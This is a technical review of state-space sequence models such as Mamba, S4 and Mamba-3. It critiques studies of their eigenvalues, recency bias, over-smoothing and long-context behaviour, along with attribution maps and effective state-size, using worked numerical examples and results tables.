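Rickenbach and colleagues assume that V is orthonormal, so the modes are at right angles. The proof requires only that V be the same at every step, but the interpretation depends on orthonormality. If the modes are not at right angles, those with small eigenvalues can combine into a large response, as in the fixed layers whose state grows before it decays. Mamba-2 meets the assumption because its transitions are diagonal, but a trained S4 matrix may not.

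The study includes attention by writing it as a recurrence. Softmax attention divides the weights at position i by a normaliser η_i, the sum of the exponentiated match scores between that position's query and all keys so far. The recurrence stores values already divided by the normaliser, so at each step it must rescale them by η_(i−1)/η_i, which is its only eigenvalue. Linear attention uses a different sum as its normaliser, and norm attention computes η_i directly from the input.

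The table gives perplexity for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the percentage of correct outputs for the other tasks. ListOps and the film-review and image classification tasks come from the Long Range Arena. Recall is the many-question task from *Zoology*.

| Model | Images | Film reviews | ListOps | Recall | WikiText-103 (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | < 1.5 | 74.3 |
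| LRU | 68.9 | 86.1 | 40.1 | < 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 53.9 | > 99 | 40.1 |
| Linear attention | 44.7 | 63.7 | 40.9 | < 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8 | 62.1 | 39.7 | > 99 | 34.4 |
| Norm attention | 48.7 | 66.4 | 41.5 | < 1.5 | 43.0 |

On the three Long Range Arena tasks, the models that did well had eigenvalues clustered near 1, at least in their first layer, and few near 0. On ListOps, where every token matters, even the attention models avoided values near 0. Mamba-2 had some eigenvalues near 0 on recall and WikiText-103, where it beat both fixed layers. Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that tasks with long memory favour eigenvalues near 1, while tasks that require selective forgetting favour some near 0.

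The recall results need another explanation, because an eigenvalue near 0 in S4 would erase relevant inputs along with irrelevant ones. The recurrence in S4 and the LRU cannot select inputs by content. Linear attention and norm attention also failed at recall, but improved substantially with a short convolution, which suggests they had trouble combining each key with the value next to it.

For attention, small eigenvalues don't necessarily mean forgetting. In a product of the ratios η_(i−1)/η_i, every normaliser except the first and last cancels. If η goes from 10 to 1,000 and back to 10, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 100, and their product is 1. Nothing has disappeared from the attention cache either. Softmax attention showed nearly equal numbers of very low and very high eigenvalues, as a fluctuating normaliser would produce. The study treats the low ones as selective forgetting and the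 ones above 1 as a possible source of instability.

### What the histograms leave out

The main figures show one head per model. The appendices add the other heads and three more random seeds, and Rickenbach and colleagues say these confirm the pattern. More seriously, a histogram discards the order of the tokens. In the example with A = −1, 99% of the eigenvalues are 0.99, but the last one removes nearly everything. A layer that resets once every hundred tokens would have almost the same peak near 1 as a layer that never resets.

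The appendix also plots performance against the share of eigenvalues between 0 and 0.5, labelled forgetting, and the share between 0.7 and 1, labelled retention. An eigenvalue of 0.7 has a half-life of about two steps, while sequences in the image task are more than 1,000 steps long. The retention group therefore mixes very short memories with very long ones. The correlation is also across architectures that differ in many ways besides their eigenvalues.

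In the study, pretrained softmax models did much better on images and film reviews than those trained only on the task, yet their eigenvalues had similar distributions. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that pretraining taught the models when to forget, which a histogram of eigenvalues can't show.

Changing the architecture gives better evidence than correlations. Adding an explicit gate to the output of attention layers moved eigenvalues away from 0 on film reviews. The team's explanation is that the gate took over selection, leaving the recurrence free for memory. On ListOps, however, the first softmax layer had low eigenvalues only with the gate. The team also gave Mamba-2 a constant step for its decay but kept its writing input-dependent. Its eigenvalues then stayed near 1, and its ListOps performance resembled S4's.

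The last experiment used eigenvalues to rank tokens. Rickenbach and colleagues took images that a norm-attention model classified correctly (890 according to the main text and 790 according to the appendix) and replaced some pixels with grey. Masking pixels whose first-layer eigenvalues were near 1 caused about five times as many errors as masking the same number of pixels with low eigenvalues. Masking with black, white or inverted pixels gave similar results.

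According to the study, a token with a low eigenvalue soon loses its influence. But in the recurrence, the eigenvalue at token i multiplies the state from before i, not token i's own contribution. In Mamba, a low eigenvalue comes with a strong write, so ranking tokens by eigenvalue might rate the most important ones as the least important. The result in norm attention could have another cause. An eigenvalue near 1 means a pixel's normaliser is close to its neighbour's, which is probably common in smooth areas, where a grey pixel creates a conspicuous edge. Repeating the test on Mamba would show whether the ranking holds for selective layers.

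### Recency bias

All of Mamba's decays lie between 0 and 1, so their products shrink with distance. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* measures the influence of input s on output t by the size of the derivative ∂y_t/∂x_s. It proves that in such diagonal layers this influence falls at least exponentially with the distance t − s, at a rate set by the largest decay, A_max.

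The theorem rules out memory that never fades, but the fading can be very slow. With A_max = 0.9999, the factor is still 0.90 after 1,000 tokens. How much the bias matters therefore depends on how fast memory decays in trained models. The study found that the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training.

Two tests show the effect on whole models. Mamba-Codestral-7B found a planted statement more often when it was near the end of a document, while position made little difference for Mistral-7B, a Transformer. The study also added noise to images fed to models as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. The table gives accuracies in per cent and includes RWKV, another recurrent design.

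| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 pixels | Noise in last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

Mamba's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Steady fading may not be the only reason, because each noisy pixel also sets its own Δ, and one large Δ would erase the image up to that point. Recording Δ at the noisy pixels would separate the two explanations.

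### Over-smoothing and polarisation

Stacking more layers extends a model's reach, but *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* reports that, with training texts of 2,048 tokens, Mamba models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. The paper attributes the decline to over-smoothing, in which the vectors at different positions become more and more alike. In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the differences between token vectors shrank quickly in the deeper layers, and faster than in a Transformer of the same size.

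Its theorem on smoothing limits the largest difference between two memory states to 1 − A_min^(T−1) times the largest difference between two of the encoded inputs that the layer writes to memory. Here A_min is the smallest decay and T is the length of the text. For A_min = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this factor is 0.99996, so the bound can hold even with almost no smoothing. The proof also requires each decay plus its step Δ to be at most 1. This is never true for A = −1, because the decay is then e^(−Δ), which is greater than 1 − Δ for every positive Δ. The measured loss of differences is therefore better evidence for over-smoothing than the theorem.

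The two problems seem to need opposite changes, since decays near 1 preserve old inputs and decays near 0 prevent mixing. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, trace both to decays that collapse into a narrow range. Their main evidence is that in over 60% of channels, the largest and smallest decays differ by less than 0.5. But decays of 0.5 and 0.999 also differ by less than 0.5, though their half-lives are 1 and 693 steps. The spread of half-lives would better measure how varied the memory is.

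Polarisation fixes the decay of one entry in each state at 1 and that of another at 0, while the other decays are learned. The first entry adds up everything written to it, and the second holds only the current token. The table gives the percentage accuracy on associative recall for different numbers of key-value pairs.

| Constant decays | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
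| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

With two layers, the entry that never decays provides all of the gain. The entry with a decay factor of 0 helps only with four layers, which fits the idea that it counteracts a problem caused by depth. However, these are small models on a synthetic task, and an entry that never decays may keep growing on a long text.

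### Texts longer than those in training

In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how Mamba behaves on texts far longer than its training length. On mathematical texts, the largest state norm in a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000, then levelled off at around 1,150. Lu and colleagues link this growth to the model's poor results on long texts.

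Earlier work had blamed the opposite problem, in which the accumulated Δ becomes so large that old inputs vanish. This led to MambaExtend, which multiplies Δ by a calibrated factor in each layer. Lu and colleagues calibrate a factor for A instead. Multiplying either one by the same number changes the decay exp(ΔA) in the same way, but a factor on Δ also scales the input written to the state. Lu and colleagues label the scaled quantity log(A) in their plots. A factor on the logarithm would raise the size of A to a power and so change the ratios between decay rates, which a common factor on Δ can't do.

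The next table gives perplexity on PG19, a collection of books.

| Model | Method | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 1.4B | Unchanged | 9.67 | 17.46 | 444.09 |
| | Scaled Δ | 4.69 | 3.55 | 1,648.0 |
| | Scaled A | 5.31 | 6.88 | 19.13 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | Unchanged | 8.66 | 91.43 | 508.88 |
| | Scaled Δ | 4.25 | 5.25 | 60.00 |
| | Scaled A | 4.44 | 8.94 | 40.00 |
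| Mamba-2, 1.3B | Unchanged | 9.52 | 115.65 | 1,479.45 |
| | Scaled Δ | 4.34 | 5.00 | 27.50 |
| | Scaled A | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.72 |

Scaling A clearly works better than scaling Δ for Mamba-2 on long texts. For Mamba-1, scaling Δ is better up to 16,000 tokens and worse at 64,000. Comparisons with the unchanged models are less reliable because the calibrated and unchanged rows may come from different test conditions. The calibrated models have half the perplexity even at 2,000 tokens, about the length used in training, and one factor per layer seems unlikely to cause such a large drop.

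Lu and colleagues also tried multiplying A by 2 or 3 in every layer, which makes the whole model forget faster. This kept the perplexity of a larger Mamba-2 model from exploding on long texts. A model can have a recency bias and still benefit from faster forgetting, because predicting the next token depends mostly on recent text. Lower perplexity at 64,000 tokens therefore doesn't show that the model remembers anything from that far back.

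The study's spectral analysis describes Mamba only loosely because its theory assumes the same transition at every token and its eigenvalue map plots exp(−|A|), which is equivalent to setting Δ to 1. The map shows A = −5 as an eigenvalue of 0.007, but at Δ = 0.01 the eigenvalue is 0.95, which gives a time constant of 20 tokens.

### Negative and complex eigenvalues

Positive decays also limit what a state can compute. The parity task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A single state entry can solve it if its eigenvalue is −1 when the input is 1 and +1 when the input is 0, because the product of the eigenvalues then changes sign with every 1 in the string. Mamba-2's decays are all positive, so their product cannot change sign.

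Mamba-3 decays its state and also rotates pairs of state entries by angles that depend on the token. Rotating a pair by 180 degrees at each 1 in the input solves parity. Rotations of the same pair can be applied in any order, so their angles add up, as the decay exponents do. Reading Mamba-3's memory therefore requires a running total of the angles for each pair as well as a running total of the decay exponents. The table gives scaled accuracies from Lahoti and colleagues, who trained the models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones.

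| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with the same rotation at every token | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The third row shows that oscillation alone is not enough and that the angle must depend on the token. The last row shows that the eigenvalues of single steps don't have to be complex. With β = 2, the delta-rule transition I − 2kkᵀ reflects the state and has eigenvalues −1 and 1. Two reflections with keys 60 degrees apart make a rotation by 120 degrees, and three such rotations restore the original state, so steps with real eigenvalues can together count modulo three.

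This affects an argument in *MIRA* (Luo, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), which classifies recurrent designs by where their eigenvalues may lie at a single token. *MIRA* lists Mamba-1, DeltaNet and the usual Gated DeltaNet as restricted to real values between 0 and 1, and argues that this restriction limits the patterns over time that a model can represent. The argument extends to products of Mamba-1's diagonal transitions, but not to products of delta-rule transitions. For example, three successive erasures with keys 60 degrees apart have a product with eigenvalues 0 and −1/8, so the state can change sign even though no single step has a negative eigenvalue.

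MIRA, the paper's own design, passes signals through a chain of K stages and allows complex eigenvalues when K is greater than 1. On artificial 200-step sequences generated by a system with complex eigenvalues, a single MIRA layer predicted the next value more accurately than a single layer of Mamba-1, RWKV-7 or attention. The task was designed to require complex eigenvalues, so the result is weak evidence about whether language requires them.

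Luo and colleagues therefore also trained language models with 65 million parameters and K set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. All the versions with complex eigenvalues had lower perplexity than the version with K = 1. But each extra stage adds a stored state, and the team reduced the model's width to keep the parameter count equal. The improvement could come from the larger memory as much as from the complex eigenvalues. Restricting a model with K = 2 to real eigenvalues would separate the two effects.

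## Writing a layer as an input-dependent matrix

A histogram of Mamba's decays shows how fast a layer forgets, but not which earlier tokens a particular output depends on. For a single text, we can use algebra to derive weights that describe this dependence. Once the model has processed the text, every decay, B_t and C_t is known, and with those values fixed the layer is linear.

Unrolling the recurrence, as for a fixed layer, gives the weight of input j in output t:

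α_(t,j) = C_t (A_t × … × A_(j+1)) B_j

For the current token, the weight reduces to C_t B_t, and for later tokens it is zero. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) call the matrix of these weights hidden attention because it has the same triangular shape as an attention matrix.

In this example, one channel has one mode, and B_t includes the step size Δ_t. The decays at tokens 2 and 3 are 0.9 and 0.5. At tokens 1 to 3, B is 1, 2 and 1, and C is 1, 1 and 3.

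| | u_1 = 3 | u_2 = 1 | u_3 = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| y_2 | 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| y_3 | 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.35 | 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 13.05 |

The recurrence gives states of 3, 4.7 and 4.35, and multiplying each by its C_t gives the same outputs. The decay at token 3 halves the first input's contribution to the state, but C_3 is three times C_2, so the input's weight rises from 0.9 in y_2 to 1.35 in y_3.

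The tokens between j and t also change the weight, unlike in a fixed layer or in Hyena. Ali and colleagues regard this dependence as the step that brought state-space layers close to attention.

The softmax in attention makes every weight positive and every row sum to 1. Hidden attention has neither property, since B and C can be negative. To draw the two kinds of matrix side by side, Ali and colleagues took the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescaled each matrix to a common range. The pictures look alike, and both show links between distant tokens mostly in the deeper layers. But they don't show which weights were negative or how large any weight was before rescaling.

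### One matrix per channel

Each channel of a Mamba-1 layer has its own step sizes and its own A, so it also has its own matrix, the sum of one matrix per state entry. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version for images, has 384 channels per layer, while a Transformer of similar size has 3 attention heads. A Mamba-1 language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 inner channels, or about 98,000 matrices for each text. At 2,000 tokens, each matrix has two million weights, although the small state limits the matrix's rank. Mamba-2 has far fewer matrices because the channels in a head share one.

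To get a single map, Ali and colleagues average the matrices of a layer's channels, add the identity matrix for the residual path, and multiply the results across layers. This procedure, called attention rollout, comes from work on Transformers. Averaging can hide a strong link between tokens. If one channel gives a pair of tokens a weight of 1 and another gives it −1, the average is zero, even though both channels carry information between them. The average also counts channels that the gate has shut. A second method, Mamba-Attribution, partly corrects this by multiplying the averaged matrix by gradients taken after the gate. The gradients also make the map specific to one class, such as "dog".

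*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead follows each token through the rest of the block. With a short convolution of width 4, token j enters the memory at its own position and the next three, so LaTIM adds up the token's contributions from all four positions. It then multiplies each channel by the gate's value at the output position and applies the output projection. This gives a vector for each pair of tokens. The vectors for all earlier tokens should add up to the block's output, apart from constant terms.

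The tokens' parts don't add up exactly, because an activation function, SiLU, is applied between the convolution and the memory. SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, so SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46 but SiLU(2) is 1.76. The error is larger for opposite inputs, since SiLU(1) + SiLU(−1) is 0.46 but SiLU(0) is 0. LaTIM applies the function to each token's part separately and accepts the error, which in a Mamba-2 model rose from 0.21 per layer in the first third of the network to 0.57 in the last. Retraining the model without this activation removed the error and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on an automatic score). The maps agreed with reference word alignments about equally well with or without the activation, so this error probably matters little for word alignment.

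LaTIM can score the vector each token contributes in several ways. The simplest score is the vector's length, but if two tokens' vectors cancel, both get high scores although together they add nothing. ALTI measures how much the output vector would shrink without the token's contribution, and would give both tokens zero if nothing else contributed. ALTI-Logit measures how much a contribution raises the score of the predicted word and traces it back through all the layers.

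### Credit for a product

Each of these maps holds some factors fixed and attributes the output to the others, so the attribution depends on which factors are fixed. For example, if y = u_1 u_2 and the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Treating u_1 as the gate gives a matrix with a weight of 2 on u_2 and attributes the whole output to u_2, while treating u_2 as the gate attributes it all to u_1. Both matrices reproduce the output exactly, so exact reproduction can't show which is right.

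| Method | Credit to u_1 = 2 | Credit to u_2 = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 as a fixed gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| u_2 as a fixed gate | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Derivative × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Drop in output when the input becomes 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The frozen weights also mispredict what happens when the inputs change. Doubling both inputs raises the output to 24, but either frozen matrix predicts 12. The true derivative includes the change in the weights:

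dy_t/du_j = α_(t,j) + Σ_k u_k × dα_(t,k)/du_j

The first term is the frozen weight. For the product, the derivatives are 3 and 2, which predict an output of 6 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 18 after doubling. This is still wrong because a derivative is accurate only for small changes. If both inputs grow by 1%, the output is 6.1206. The derivative predicts 6.12, while the frozen matrix predicts 6.06, which includes only about half the true change.

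Mamba's memory multiplies the layer's input by B_t and C_t, which are themselves linear in that input. If the step sizes stayed the same, doubling every channel would therefore multiply the memory's output by eight, whereas a matrix frozen at its original values would only double it.

The omission matters most for tokens that erase earlier inputs from the state. Suppose that token 2 in the three-token example has an input of 0 in this channel but, because of its other channels, a decay of 0.01. Then y_3 is 6.045. Without token 2, the first input would not be multiplied by that decay, and y_3 would be 10.5. Token 2 therefore reduces the output by over 40%, but its contribution in the map is zero. The derivative with respect to the other channels would measure the effect of a small change in the decay.

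### Relevance propagation

One way to assign credit is to multiply each input by its derivative, including the change in the weights. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) finds that this method violates conservation, the requirement that the scores of all inputs add up to the output being explained. The violation occurs in three parts of a Mamba block: the SiLU activation, the input-dependent parameters and the final gate.

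Their method, MambaLRP, changes the backward pass that computes the derivatives. It treats A_t, B_t, C_t and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants, so credit flows through the memory along the hidden attention weights. At the gate, it treats half of the product as constant, which gives each factor half of the credit, as in the table's third row. Holding only the gate constant would also conserve the total credit, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that it did worse in their tests. One backward pass scores every input token for the chosen output without building a matrix.

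They checked conservation on a language model that classifies film reviews and on a Vision Mamba that classifies photographs. With derivative times input, the sum of the scores was often far from the output. With MambaLRP, the sum was close, and the remaining gap came from constants in the network that belong to no input. The check confirms that the scores add up correctly. It doesn't show whether the credit went to the right tokens, since the scores in the first three rows of the table all conserve the total but disagree completely.

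### Deleting parts of the input

If a map ranks the parts of an input by their effect on the output, we can test the ranking by removing those parts and running the model again. Ali and colleagues blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels. The table gives the average accuracy over that range, in per cent.

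| Map | Mamba, highest first | Mamba, lowest first | Transformer, highest first | Transformer, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 17.3 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 48.1 |

A random ranking would give about the same accuracy in both orders. For Mamba, the gap between the two orders was 17 points with averaged weights and 23 with the other two maps, so the frozen weights predict something about the model's behaviour despite what they leave out. Part of the gap could arise because photographs usually show the object near the centre. A map that always highlighted the centre would be a useful baseline, because it would do better than a random one while containing no information about the model.

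The columns for Mamba and the Transformer are harder to compare. Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to black patches in general. A black patch, like a noisy pixel, may also erase the memory of what came before it. The drop in accuracy would then reflect both the loss of the patch and the damage to the memory of other patches. Repeating the test with blurred or exchanged patches would show how much the result depends on what replaces the original patch.

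In tests of larger language models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, maps for Mamba scored 0.915 and 0.918 at two model sizes, while an established method for Transformers scored 0.909 and 0.920. The two methods did about equally well on their own models, but the tests didn't compare different maps of the same Mamba model.

Deletion tests mostly check the order of the scores. A stricter test would change an input slightly, predict the new output from the map, and compare it with the model's actual output. The product example suggests that frozen weights would often fail this test where gates matter, even if they ranked the tokens well.

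### Tasks with a known answer

In some tasks, the right output requires a particular input. Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. A model that copies random strings correctly must get each token from its place in the source, so a good map should show a diagonal line. Three neighbouring diagonals count as correct, to allow for small shifts. The table gives AUC and average precision. AUC is the chance that a correct pair of tokens scores higher than an incorrect one, and average precision is high when correct pairs rank at the top.

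| Map | Mamba-1, AUC | Mamba-1, precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

LaTIM did best in both models, by a wide margin in Mamba-2. MambaLRP scored below 0.5, the value expected from random scores, which is surprising because it was built to trace a model's output to its inputs.

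The known answer applies to the whole model, but one layer may do only part of the copying, so Pitorro and Treviso chose the layer where copying seemed to happen (layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2). A faithful map of another layer could have no diagonal. The test also checks only where the largest scores are, so a map could pass even if its scores are wrong about how strongly the output responds to each token.

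In a retrieval test, a LaTIM map pointed to a bias toward the first name in a text, which the team then measured. They gave Mamba-2 models a 1,024-token text containing several named numbers and asked for one of them. A 370-million-parameter model wrongly answered one question with the first name's number, and its map did not focus on the correct name. Over 1,000 texts with two names, this model was right 65.4% of the time when asked for the first name's number and 47.3% when asked for the second's. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 81.7% and 43.6%. With four names, all four model sizes again did much better on the first.

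This bias is the opposite of the recency bias in Mamba-Codestral-7B, which found planted statements more easily near the end of a document. The accuracy figures alone establish the bias. They support LaTIM only in that its maps are consistent with them, showing more weight on the first name. Reducing that weight and checking whether the answers improve would test whether it causes the errors.

### Agreement with people

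Word alignments provide another reference. In a translation from German, each English word usually has a German counterpart, and people can mark the pairs. Pitorro and Treviso compared their maps with such pairs, using an error rate that is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for none. These are the results for Mamba-1 on alignments made by hand:

| Map | Layers used | 130 million parameters | 370 million parameters |
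|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | Best one | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LaTIM, length | Best one | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | All | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MambaLRP | All | 0.50 | 0.47 |

LaTIM's small lead over MambaLRP comes from comparing LaTIM's best single layer with MambaLRP's map of the whole network. Picking the best of dozens of layers gives LaTIM many chances to match the reference. Among the maps that use all layers, MambaLRP did better.

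A low error rate means that the map agrees with a translator's alignment of the words. But the model may depend on other words for good reasons, such as a distant noun that determines a pronoun, and a faithful map would then disagree with the alignment. The same problem affects segmentation tests, in which a map scores well if it covers the object in a photograph. If a network recognised ducks by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly. In one such test, Ali and colleagues' attribution map classified 74.7% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 71.2% for a map based on relevance propagation and 79.3% for the Transformer's map.

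*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares maps from three networks with recordings of where people looked. The images were bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces. The networks were ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), a Vision Transformer and Vision Mamba, and none of them was trained on the gaze data. The table shows overlap (a similarity score from 0 to 1) and the correlation between the map and the gaze pattern. The ResNet-50 maps come from Score-CAM, which weights the network's feature maps by their effect on the class score.

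| Images | Network | Overlap | Correlation | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 84.5 |
| | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.60 | 87.6 |
| | Mamba | 0.34 | 0.13 | 84.3 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 78.5 |
| | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.16 | 81.3 |
| | Mamba | 0.82 | −0.01 | 63.6 |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 96.3 |
| | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.46 | 97.9 |
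| | Mamba | 0.36 | −0.11 | 97.2 |

On X-rays, Mamba had the highest overlap with the gaze data and the lowest accuracy. With a correlation near zero, the high overlap may mean only that both patterns were spread out. A completely even map contains no information about where anyone looked, yet it has an overlap of 0.69 with a gaze pattern that covers half the image evenly, and more with a broader pattern. Stefani and colleagues conclude instead that Mamba found the right region but not the right intensities within it. Their X-ray gaze data come from a single radiologist.

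Stefani and colleagues used a different method for each network, so their comparison of networks is also a comparison of methods. For Mamba, they used MambaLRP and kept only the positive scores. They describe its gate rule as giving all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split the credit equally between the two. If Stefani and colleagues' code matches their description, some of Mamba's disagreement with human gaze could come from the rule. Running both rules on the same images would show how much.

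Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human gaze doesn't make a model better, and their results support this. Mamba classified faces slightly more accurately than ResNet-50, even though its map had almost no overlap with where people looked. On X-rays, freezing most of the Transformer's weights during training raised its map's overlap with gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%. Comparing a map with gaze can show whether a doctor would find the map familiar, but testing whether the network uses the highlighted region requires changing that region and running the network again.

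## Measuring how much state each input uses

The input-dependent matrix of one channel can have millions of weights, but everything the past contributes to later outputs passes through the state, which may hold only 16 numbers. The matrix shows how many of those numbers a text needs at each position. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective state-size at position i as the rank of the block of the matrix whose columns are the inputs before i and whose rows are the outputs from i onwards. This rank can't exceed the number of earlier tokens or the number of remaining ones, so it is always small near both ends of a text.

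### Two texts in a layer with two modes

Consider one channel with two modes that have decays of 0.9 and 0.5 at every token. The output reads both modes with a weight of 1. In the first text, token 1 writes only to the slow mode and token 2 only to the fast one. In the second text, both tokens write to the slow mode. These are the weights of tokens 1 and 2 in the outputs at tokens 3 and 4:

| | Text 1, token 1 | Text 1, token 2 | Text 2, token 1 | Text 2, token 2 |
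|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 3 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Output 4 | 0.729 | 0.25 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

In the second text, the lower row is 0.9 times the upper one, so the rank is 1 and a single number could carry everything the later outputs use from tokens 1 and 2. In the first text, the rank is 2. The layer has the same state size in both cases, but only the first text uses all of it.

Rounding errors give almost any computed matrix full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues use two approximate versions, both based on the singular values of the block. The tolerance version counts the singular values above a chosen threshold. For the first text, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.13, so the count is 2 with a threshold of 0.1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.2. The entropy version needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_1, p_2 and so on, and computes

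exp(−Σ p_m ln p_m)

This gives 1.38 for the first text and 1 for the second.

The entropy version ignores the overall size of the weights. If both modes contributed a thousand times less to the output, the entropy version would still give 1.38, but the tolerance version would fall to zero at either threshold. However, the same threshold means different things in layers whose weights differ in scale.

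### The smallest possible state

The block is a product of two matrices. One maps the past inputs to the N entries of the state, and the other maps the state to the later outputs. The block's rank is therefore at most N.

For a fixed layer, the block's rank is also the size of the smallest state that can reproduce the layer's output. Parnichkun and colleagues prove this by factoring a block of rank r into two matrices with inner dimension r. The r numbers passed between these matrices can serve as the state at that position, and comparing the factors at neighbouring positions gives the matrices that update the state. The block plays the same role as the Hankel matrix of a fixed filter.

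In a selective layer, this construction uses information from later tokens. Suppose that in the first text, tokens 3 and 4 read only the slow mode. The weights of token 2 are then zero, and so the rank and the effective state-size are 1. But after token 2, later tokens could still read either mode, so the model has to keep both, which takes a state of size 2. For selective layers, the measure is therefore only a lower bound on the state a model needs when it processes text from left to right.

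Parnichkun and colleagues also describe the block's rank as the smaller of its two factors' ranks, though it can be lower. If past inputs affect only the fast mode and future outputs depend only on the slow one, both factors have rank 1 but their product is zero.

The main practical obstacle is computation time. For d channels and ℓ tokens, computing the singular values at one position takes time of order dℓ³, or ℓ²nd using the fact that the state has only n entries. S5 mixes all its channels in one state, so it needs time of order (dℓ)³.

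### Effective state-size and recall

Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models on the many-question recall task from *Zoology*, with 8 to 128 key-value pairs and up to 2,048 tokens. The models had two sequence layers, each followed by a network that processes each position separately. The sequence layers used either softmax attention or one of three recurrent designs: linear attention, which never decays its state; weighted linear attention, which has learned but fixed decays; and gated linear attention, which computes its decays from the input. The recurrent models had 8 to 128 state entries per channel.

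Across all these models, accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state-size per key-value pair than with actual state size per pair. The correlation mostly disappears without dividing by the number of pairs. That number also measures how hard the task is, which must account for part of the correlation. But both sizes are divided by the same number, so task difficulty doesn't explain why effective size correlates more strongly than actual size. Selective copying and a compression task gave similar results.

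Effective state-size also tended to rise with accuracy during training, mainly when memory was scarce. For gated linear attention with 8 state entries and 128 pairs, the correlation over training was 0.9. With 128 entries and 8 pairs, it was about zero, as one would expect if the model can learn an easy task without using more of its state. In one exception, the attention model's effective state-size kept falling after the model had solved the task.

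The measure separates two kinds of failure. In state saturation, the effective size is close to the actual size and the model needs a larger state. In state collapse, the model has enough state but does not learn to use it. With 128 pairs, both designs with learned decays showed state collapse, while linear attention did not. The entropy version did not detect the collapse because all the singular values were small together, so the team used the tolerance version with a threshold of 0.001.

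The likely cause is that products of decays shrink with distance. To test this, Parnichkun and colleagues added a training penalty that pulled the second layer's decays towards 1. The two designs with learned decays had done worse than linear attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens, but with the penalty they did better. This shows that the decays were a cause of the failure, but it doesn't isolate effective state-size, because longer memory could help recall in other ways.

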